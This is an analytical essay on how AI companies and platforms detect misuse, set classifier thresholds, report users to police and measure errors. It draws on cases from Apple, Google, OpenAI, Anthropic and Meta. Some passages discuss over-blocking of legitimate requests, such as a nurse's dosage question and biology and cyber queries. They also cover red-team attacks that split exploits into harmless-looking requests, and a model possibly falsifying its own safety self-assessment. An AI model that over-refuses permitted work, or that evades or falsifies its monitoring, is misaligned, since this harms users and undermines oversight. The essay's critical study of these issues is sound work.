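A queue sorted by score puts the spam first and the threat last. Sorting by expected harm puts the coding session first, but coding sessions take so long to read that reviewing them prevents only 450 units of harm an hour, compared with 540 for spam and 1,500 for threats. Urgency also matters, because if someone threatens to act tonight, reviewing the message three days later does little good.

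### A model that assesses its own conversations

Claude has helped Anthropic sort the queue since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

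The check takes little computing because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory. It only has to read the new instruction and write a few tokens. The extra computing is less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both models miss. Anthropic also used a stronger model as the teacher in training, and Claude may have learned to miss the same harms as its teacher.

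Even with a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment would flag 9,990 harmless requests in the running example, along with 780 harmful ones, enough work for 54 reviewers. A smaller team couldn't review them all, so the method's value to that team depends on how well the priority score ranks urgent cases. The 94% figure shows that self-assessment flags most urgent cases, but not how near the top of the queue they appear.

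According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try again. Attackers get no such feedback when self-assessment runs in the background. Every night the system groups the flags by organization, and accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team. One search found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.

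A model that deceived its users could also falsify its self-assessment, so the method is better suited to catching misuse by people than misconduct by the model.

### Predicting which verdicts are right

Some business customers don't let an AI company keep their conversations, which makes ordinary review impossible. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that Anthropic opened a public beta in November 2026 of a service that looks for misuse spread across many of these customers' requests while the data stays in their own cloud.

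In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate which of a guard's verdicts are right when no person may read the text. A second model receives the text and the guard's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is correct. It learns from public, human-labeled data. To simulate unfamiliar traffic, the researchers tested it on each of 13 data sets in turn, using only the other 12 for training. The most accurate versions used GPT-5.4, prompted with ten examples.

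| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy in predicting whether the guard was right | Share of the guard's errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 62% |

The guard's own accuracy is the right baseline, because somebody who trusted every verdict would be right that often. But these gains may reflect GPT-5.4's own ability to classify content more than any skill at predicting whether the guard is correct. When a verdict can only be "safe" or "unsafe", knowing that it is wrong is the same as knowing the right answer. A model that is 84% accurate about the verdicts is therefore an 84% accurate classifier, and a company that can afford to run it on all its traffic might replace the guard with it.

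Ranking the verdicts by how likely they are to be right is more useful for saving reviewers' time. At the best settings, between 37.5% and 52% of verdicts could stand without review if the company accepted errors in 15% of them. The rest would still need a reviewer or some other check. These shares come from test data on which the guards got roughly a third or more of the items wrong, so they are a poor guide to live traffic, where nearly all "safe" verdicts are right and most flags at a low threshold are wrong.

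Faulkner and colleagues also tested a stricter setting in which not even a model may read the text. They converted each text into a string of 3,072 bits with random noise added, and a small network predicted correctness from those bits. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 3.1 points for two of the guards and fell by 0.5 points for Qwen3Guard. Most of the benefit was lost when no model could read the text.

### Evidence that adds up over an account

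Several flags on one account can be strong evidence even if each flag is weak. Apple relied on this in a plan it announced in August 2021 to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos users uploaded to iCloud. The user's device would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with those of known images. Encryption would prevent Apple from seeing any match until an account had about 30. A reviewer would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and notify NCMEC.

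The mathematics of requiring several matches is simple if false matches are independent. Let λ be the number of false matches expected on an innocent account. When λ is small, the chance of at least k false matches is approximately

P(k or more) ≈ λ^k / k!

With λ = 0.01, 1% of accounts get one false match, about 1 in 20,000 get two, and about 1 in 6 million get three. In a service with 100 million innocent accounts, acting on one match would wrongly flag a million people, while waiting for three would wrongly flag about 17.

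Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) explains why the company chose a threshold of 30, which looks excessive by this reasoning. Apple had found three false matches in a test of 100 million photos, but it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. It also wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any account to stay below one in a trillion, even for an enormous photo library. At the assumed rate, a library of 5 million photos would contain five false matches on average, and a threshold of 30 would still meet the target.

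The formula fails when one mistake makes another more likely. People often take several pictures of the same scene, and a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. If false matches always came in threes, an average of 0.01 per account would mean that about 1 account in 300 had three of them, instead of 1 in 6 million.

Mistakes can also concentrate on certain people. Suppose that 1% of accounts belong to users whose work resembles misuse, and that these users get one false flag each on average, while everyone else gets none. The average across all accounts is still 0.01 false flags, but about 8% of those users, or 1 in 1,200 accounts overall, would get three or more. Attackers can also deliberately concentrate false flags on one person. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had made harmless images with the same fingerprints as unrelated images, and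 somebody could send such harmless images to a victim in bulk. Apple planned a second, separate fingerprint check on its servers partly for this reason.

Critics objected mainly to the scanning itself, which they feared governments would extend to other material. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

Chatbot accounts fit the simple formula even less well, because people send a lot of messages. At threshold B, someone who sends 20 requests a day gets an average of 0.3 false flags a month, and about 1 in 280 such users would reach three by chance. At threshold A, the average is six, and nearly all such users would reach three. A rule that counts flags therefore has to account for how much a person uses the service, and whether the flags come from one long conversation, such as a murder mystery, or from several unrelated ones.

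### A father's photos

In February 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's cloud, where a classifier flagged them as possible child abuse. Google closed his account over this single incident, two days after he took the photos. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, August 2022).

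Matching against known images, as Apple planned to do, could have flagged a new photo only by accident. Google's classifier can flag new photos, so it can find abuse that nobody has reported yet, but it scores pictures without information about why someone took them. Google's human reviewers didn't correct the mistake. Human review adds little if the reviewer sees the same picture as the classifier but not the messages from the doctor's office.

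The father lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number, since Google was also his phone company. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and Google's report reached the San Francisco police, who obtained a warrant for his Google data. Their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't contact him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked.

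Google refused to restore the father's account even after he sent it the police report. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, and that it had also found a troubling video in the account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father said he didn't remember the video but it sounded like a private family moment. He decided a lawsuit wasn't worth the roughly $7,000 it would cost, so no court ruled on Google's decision. Hill reported in November 2023 that Google had since given people accused of this offense more opportunity to explain the context in an appeal.

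Closing the whole account was much harsher than the evidence required. Google could have removed the photos and suspended sharing while it asked the father for an explanation, and left his email and phone working. A real abuser might use the extra days to delete evidence or harm a child, but Google could have preserved the data without cutting off the father's phone service.

### Raine v. OpenAI

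Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, citing the company's own classifier scores as part of their case. According to their complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that the systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

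If those figures are right, even a strict threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags, so the threshold wasn't the problem. The flags aren't independent, because they came from one person's continuing conversation, and the scores may not be calibrated probabilities. But the company could have justified having someone read the conversation with less evidence than 23 independent flags.

OpenAI denies causing the death. In a court filing in November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). So the two sides partly disagree about what counts as intervening. Suggesting that someone seek help may be the right response for many people, but after dozens of suggestions have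 failed, another is unlikely to work. A policy that scores each message separately cannot take those earlier failures into account.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the parents want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts and end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm. Ending the conversation would stop the model from giving dangerous information, but it could leave a distressed person alone. A model that withholds the information and keeps talking might do better, provided it refuses reliably over months of conversation.

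In the amended complaint of October 2025, the family shifted their focus from detection to the rules for responding. They alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before the death, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time. They also changed their accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

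OpenAI introduced parental controls in the fall of 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's may get an alert if the system and trained reviewers find signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and the controls don't help teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account. In April 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts.

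Families' lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT were still before a San Francisco court at the start of December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account. It didn't contact the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's policy chief O'Leary (2026) wrote to a Canadian minister. Employees had debated telling the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by CGTN (2026).

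In February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The classifier and the reviewers had both found something wrong. The dispute is about the gap between the threshold for closing an account and the higher one for calling the police. The gap makes sense because a ban harms a harmless user much less than a police investigation does. But a ban also prevents much less harm if the attacker doesn't need the chatbot. It protects the service from misuse but may do almost nothing for the eventual victims, and the company sees less of what the person does next.

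The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria several months before the letter. Reviewers no longer need a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria. That claim is easier to make after the attack, and a fair test would also count the harmless accounts referred to the police under the new criteria, for which O'Leary gave no figure. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

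OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles flags. Trained staff examine a flag in the context of the conversation and the account's earlier behavior. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal bans.

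### When to call the police

The rule for milder responses applies here too. A report is worthwhile if the probability of an attack exceeds b/(b + h), where b is the harm a mistaken report does and h is the harm a correct report prevents. Suppose an attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken police visits, and a report lets the police prevent one attack in five. Then h is 2,000 times b, and the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.05% chance of attacking, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

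If the police receive so many reports that they prevent only one attack in 50, h falls to 200 and the threshold rises to 0.5%. Police departments have review queues too, so a company that lowers its threshold can make every other company's reports less useful.

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the company has only some of the relevant information. The police may know that someone owns guns or has threatened a neighbor, and can combine that with a conversation that seems ambiguous by itself. People who plan violence also have no reason to give a chatbot the date and place, so a rule that requires those details will miss many of them.

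But chatbot users say many things they don't mean. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports that Anthropic made within six weeks. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police. He said he had been joking, and as of September 4 he hadn't been arrested or charged. The other user, a woman in Florida, wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge, as *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

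According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, Anthropic passed a man's messages and data to the FBI after he threatened its headquarters in a chat. South Korean police then visited him in December and found nothing dangerous.

It is hard to judge from such cases whether the threshold is right, because a police visit that persuades someone to give up a plan looks much like a false alarm. The speed of review is easier to judge. The San Francisco user wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday morning, which would have been too late if he had meant to act that weekend.

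A lower threshold reduces users' privacy even if the company reports nothing to the police, because staff read more conversations. At threshold A, more than nine in ten of the flagged requests that reviewers read would come from people doing nothing wrong. The company might catch a few more dangerous people by monitoring more closely, but users who know about the monitoring may stop confiding in the chatbot.

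That could cancel the gain. Suppose a company reports 30% of the people who describe real plans for violence, and a lower threshold would raise this to 40%. If a quarter of them then stop telling the chatbot about their plans, the company reports 40% of the remaining 75%, which is 30% of the original group. Many people who would never have acted on their violent or suicidal thoughts might also lose a conversation that helped. These percentages are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller, because people who treat a chatbot as a diary may not be thinking about who else can read it.

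The risk of driving people away is probably greatest with self-harm, where the user is also the person in danger and may fear the police. In 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. A mistaken message to a parent or trusted contact usually does less damage than a mistaken police visit, and a warranted message may help more, so a company can justify sending one on weaker evidence. The exception is when a teenager's parents are part of the danger, and a classifier may not be able to tell that from the conversation.

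OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much they explain about reporting users to the police. OpenAI has published its general standard of imminent and credible risk. Brinsa complains that he can't find Anthropic's threshold, who applies it, or what happens to conversations that fall short of it. Publishing exact criteria would help a careful attacker stay below them, but that is no reason to withhold the number of reports or how many the police found to be mistaken. OpenAI has argued in court that it had no duty to warn anyone before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, because it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

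## Measuring errors and moving thresholds after launch

When a company acts on a flag, it loses some of the evidence it needs to tell whether the flag was right. For example, if it blocks a request for a network scanner, it never learns what the user would have done with the script. Nobody has a reason to look again at the requests it lets through, either.

### Blocked requests leave no outcome

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, in a paper of that name about judges and bail. A court finds out whether defendants return for a hearing only if a judge releases them, and those released aren't a random sample of all defendants.

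Because outcomes are missing for refused cases, past data can test a stricter rule but not a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. It had no repayment record for loans that an officer had refused and the AI would have approved.

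In a safety pipeline, raising the threshold makes the rule more lenient. Suppose the service in the running example blocks at threshold A. If it moved to the higher threshold B, it would answer 9,740 requests a day that it now blocks, and outcomes alone can't show whether all, some or none of them would lead to harm. A service considering a move from B to A has more evidence, because it answered those requests and can read the rest of each conversation.

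AI companies have one advantage over courts, because a reviewer can still read a blocked request and judge whether it looks harmful. But the reviewer can't see how the model would have answered or what the user would have asked next, which might have made the purpose obvious.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' partial solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released and has the algorithm jail some of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. A company could do something similar if it used different thresholds in different products. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead uses cases on which experts agree, treating agreement as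 a sign that they are right. That seems riskier for content reviewers, who may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same handbook.

A randomized trial provides better evidence than either. The company assigns users at random to one of two thresholds and compares the results. D'Amour notes that such comparisons assume that a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. An attacker with an account in each group would break that assumption. For harms like biological weapons, few people would accept a company answering a random share of suspicious requests in order to measure its error rate.

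### Misses in unflagged traffic

At threshold A, 50 of the 989,060 unflagged requests each day are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests contains 0.5 harmful ones on average, and about 60% of such samples contain none. A reviewer who reads 200 requests a day would need 50 days to get through one sample. If the reviewer found nothing harmful, the company could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 harmful requests a day were getting through, so the miss rate could still be as high as 24%.

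Sampling by score finds more misses. Suppose that 40 of the 50 misses are among the 1% of unflagged requests that score just below the threshold. If the reviewer reads 5,000 requests from that band and 5,000 from the rest, the sample will contain about 20 misses, compared with an average of half a miss in a random sample of the same size. To estimate the total, the company weights each miss by the number of requests in its band divided by the number sampled, so a miss from the top band counts as about two and one from the rest counts as 196.

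This estimate is right on average but usually too low. About 95% of the time, the reviewer finds none of the 10 low-scoring misses and the company estimates 40. The other 5% of the time, the reviewer finds one and the estimate rises to about 236. Skilled attackers also produce low-scoring misses, so the method is least reliable for the misses the company most needs to measure.

Another option is to run a stronger, slower classifier over the unflagged traffic. If it catches 90% of the misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it will return 45 real misses and about 990 harmless requests, which one reviewer can sort in a week. Without that review, a company would think it had 20 times as many misses as it does. This method doesn't find harms that both classifiers miss.

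### Trials, appeals and attacks

A company can also collect evidence before it acts on a new classifier's flags. One way is a shadow deployment, in which an older classifier still controls blocking, as Anthropic did with Constitutional Classifiers++. Another is a log-only rollout with no blocking. In both cases, the new classifier doesn't stop the conversations it flags, so reviewers can see how they continue.

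Shadow deployments and log-only rollouts both make a new classifier look harder to evade than it is, because attackers have no reason to change their wording if it never causes a refusal. In a shadow deployment, the old classifier also cuts some conversations short, so the new one never sees the rest of them. A log-only rollout avoids that problem but lets the harm happen, which is more acceptable when the classifier detects spam than when it detects requests about nerve agents.

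Appeals reveal only the false positives that users contest. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes the same bias in medicine, where income and the severity of symptoms affect whether a sick person sees a doctor. Statisticians correct for it with a propensity score, the probability that a case of a given kind is identified. Suppose 40 security engineers and 10 nurses win appeals in a month. If one in five wrongly blocked engineers appeals but only one in 50 nurses does, the classifier wrongly blocked about 200 engineers and 500 nurses, and a company that relied on the raw counts would fix the smaller problem.

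Nobody appeals when a classifier misses a harmful request, and the victim of a cyberattack rarely knows that a chatbot helped, so companies hire red-teamers to produce misses on purpose. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not how often real attackers use it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded on two, both dual-use. Its failure on all 100 harmful questions is reassuring, but only about that attacker and similar questions.

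Red-teaming can also reveal failures that a count of misses would leave out. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits, and reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split an attack into harmless-looking requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps, even though no single request was a miss under the policy.

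### Measuring the change instead of the level

Measuring how a threshold change affects misses is much easier than counting all misses. If a service moves from threshold A to threshold B, only the 9,740 daily requests that score between them are treated differently. About 26 of every 1,000 are harmful, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them, which takes a week, can estimate that the move adds roughly 160 to 340 misses a day. The 50 requests that score below both thresholds don't affect the comparison.

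The same method works for a retrained classifier. Reviewers read a sample of the requests that only the old version flags and a sample of those that only the new version flags. Unlike a higher threshold, a better classifier can reduce both false positives and misses. For example, each day a new version might clear 9,000 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones that the old version flagged, and catch 30 harmful ones that the old version missed. False positives would fall by 90%, and there would be 10 fewer misses a day.

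A company can also change its definition of harm, which changes what counts as an error. If it decides to allow a kind of request that it used to block, the number of flagged requests falls even if the classifier is no better at recognizing any kind of request.

### The August 2026 biology update

The update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing combined several of these changes. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in more detail which harmless uses are exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules.

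Anthropic expected total fallbacks to drop by about 67% on Claude.ai but only 7% on its developer platform. If the 85% cut in biology fallbacks applied equally to both, biology had been causing about 79% of fallbacks on Claude.ai and about 8% on the platform.

An outside test from the time of the launch suggests how much the safeguards could be improved. The website seconds0 reports that it gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 15 in computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Anyone can rerun a fixed set like this after an update, though it measures only false positives.

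Anthropic published much less about misses. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate for either version. An 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether misses increased. In the running example, moving from threshold A to B cuts flags by 89% without any retraining, but multiplies misses by six.

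The rewritten rules and the retraining are good reasons to think the classifier improved. But Anthropic also describes moving the classifier's boundary into its safety margin, a band of requests that it had blocked as a precaution even though they were very likely harmless. Such a margin also stops some dangerous requests disguised as harmless ones, so shrinking it probably lets a few more through unless the classifier has become better at recognizing them. Anthropic could show how many by publishing the share of harmful requests among those the old version flagged and the new one clears.

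### Fable 5.1 and a new definition

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave a similar figure for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, reporting that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Logan Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's wording, which gives the reduction as an average for Claude Code users, compared with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Kelly then describes the figure as a 60% cut in false positives, but Anthropic's wording covers all interventions, including correct ones.

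The difference matters because Anthropic had also changed what it allows. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 would not do. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to be working without the source. So some of the interventions that disappeared were correct under the old rules. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and a wider margin by itself would increase false positives.

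The system card has better evidence that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Using the older models' traffic is a sensible way around selective labels, since it tests a stricter system on conversations that a more lenient one allowed to continue. But users of the older models may ask for different things than Fable's users, and the result depends on which sessions the language model counted as defensive.

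Anthropic also tested for misses on a set of harmful cyber examples, and the new classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning their score is perfect or nearly perfect. That is reassuring for known examples, but the test can no longer show whether the next version is better or worse.

### Meta raises its threshold

The largest public example of a threshold change comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025, it announced that it would accept more harmful posts so that it would wrongly remove fewer others. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two of every 10 removals may have been mistakes. Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off those that made too many errors, gave others more signals and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.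 It also began to rely more on users' reports for less serious violations.

Meta estimates misses by measuring prevalence, the share of content views that show something against its rules. It estimates false positives by having people recheck a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two reviewers may label the same post, and a third breaks any tie.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
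|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals (all Meta platforms) | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Down by half in the US | About 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, except for a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the drop in US mistakes at more than 75% on a weekly basis. The number was still large in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook alone, according to Particle News.

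Violent content roughly tripled over the same period, while most other categories stayed about the same. The threshold explains only part of the rise. Meta attributed some of the early increase to its work on reducing mistakes. It attributed the third-quarter jump largely to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)), and the 2026 increase to real-world events (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026)). Outsiders can't check these explanations, but Meta could test the one about reviewers by having the retrained staff relabel an old sample. The series may soon have another break, because Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

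The fall in mistakes also partly reflects the fall in removals. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals dropped by as much as 50%. Suppose Meta went from 100 removals, 85 of them correct, to 50 removals, 45 of them correct. Mistakes would fall by two-thirds, from 15 to 5, but it would also leave up 40 posts that it used to remove correctly.

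A later drop in nudity on Facebook looks more like the result of a better classifier than a changed threshold. Its prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used language models to find posts that its older systems had missed. Overall precision stayed at about 91%, but that figure covers all kinds of content, so wrongful removals for nudity could have risen without changing it much.

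### What outsiders found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that abusive comments of all kinds rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

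The total number of comments in the study also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending more political posts. As a share of comments, threats rose by about 66% and abuse by about 28%. These rates are closer to the effect of weaker moderation, but the counts also matter because a politician who gets four times as many threats is worse off regardless of how many friendly comments come with them. Language models labeled the comments with about 79% accuracy, so the counts are rough. The study also had no comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of Meta's decision from that of a year of unusual political violence.

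Meta questioned the findings and said that the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. Both could be right, because comments on 100 politicians' pages are a tiny part of what people view on Facebook, and abuse there can multiply without noticeably changing the overall prevalence. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, viewed the change more favorably and called the halving of mistakes "startling".

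### Drift and adaptation

Error rates also change when the threshold stays fixed. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. Changes in what users send can also shift error rates.

Counting flags is the easiest way to notice a change, but it doesn't identify the cause. Threshold B in the running example produces about 1,200 flags a day, and chance moves that number by about 35. A lasting rise to 1,300 is therefore worth investigating. If the extra 100 flags are harmless requests, precision drops from 58% to 54%, and if they are attacks, it rises to 62%. One reviewer can usually find out which by reading about 400 flags over two days.

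A fall in flags can mean fewer harmful requests or more misses. Suppose the number of harmful requests caught at threshold B drops from 700 a day to 500. If the miss rate is still 30%, attackers are sending about 714 harmful requests a day instead of 1,000. Or they may still be sending 1,000 but have learned to avoid the classifier, raising the miss rate to 50%. The flag count is the same in both cases, so the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as fresh red-teaming, a stronger model's labels on unflagged traffic, or reports from victims and investigators.

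### Errors that fall on particular groups

Meta samples posts in many languages but gives one global precision figure for each platform, so a high error rate in one language can go unnoticed. If a language accounted for 1% of removals and half of those were wrong, the global figure would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 removals would include about 100 in that language, which is enough to notice a 50% error rate but not to track small changes. To track those, Meta would have to sample that language more heavily.

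The same group can suffer from both kinds of error. When Meta announced its changes, the digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed the admission that automated moderation made mistakes, and cited reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. A higher threshold should reduce that kind of error, but it also misses more abuse, which harms frequent targets more than other people. The Anti-Defamation League found that antisemitic comments aimed at 30 Jewish members of Congress rose by 500% after the change, according to JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*.

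## Who is accountable for a decision made in layers

Error rates describe thousands of decisions at once, but a person who is wrongly refused wants to know who is responsible for that refusal. Suppose a hospital buys its staff a chatbot from a software vendor, which built it on an AI company's model and added a moderation filter. A nurse asks the chatbot for the lethal dose of a common painkiller, as in the earlier example, and it refuses. At least seven choices shaped that refusal.

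| Choice | Who made it | What they could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | The AI company's policy staff | Exempt clinical questions |
| How to train the classifier | Its engineers and data labelers | Include more questions from medical staff |
| The threshold | Its safety team | Set it at 0.7 instead of 0.6 |
| The action policy | Its product managers | Answer with a warning |
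| The product's configuration | The vendor | Tell the classifiers that the users work in a hospital |
| The purchase | The hospital | Test the chatbot on the ward's own questions first |
| The review of the nurse's complaint | A support employee | Reverse the refusal |

Everyone in the table can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the refusal.

### When no layer made the difference

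Under a common legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the AI company's classifier blocks the nurse's question, and the vendor's filter would have blocked it too. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the refusal, so by this test neither caused it.

A cascade gives the opposite result, because the service blocks a request only if both checks flag it. If either check had not flagged the nurse's request, the nurse would have got an answer, so both caused the refusal. The people behind each check can say that the other should have caught the mistake.

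Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that covers both situations. It counts the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before this one made a difference. The degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each voter in the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1. The two filters that would each block the nurse get 1/2 each, and the two stages of the cascade get 1 each.

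The measure covers only causation. A filter gets the same value whether it stops a poisoner or a nurse, so someone still has to judge whether the choice behind the block was reasonable.

### Rerunning the decision

Courts can rarely replay an event with one fact changed, but a company can often replay a classifier. Suppose the AI company's classifier gave the nurse's question 0.62, against a threshold of 0.6, and the vendor's filter gave it 0.55, against a threshold of 0.5. An investigator might get these results:

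| What the investigator changes | AI company's classifier | Vendor's filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62, block | 0.55, block | Refusal |
| AI company's threshold, from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.62, allow | 0.55, block | Refusal |
| Vendor's filter, from blocking to logging | 0.62, block | 0.55, log | Refusal |
| Both of those settings | 0.62, allow | 0.55, log | Answer |
| Adds a note that the users are hospital staff | 0.31, allow | 0.35, allow | Answer |

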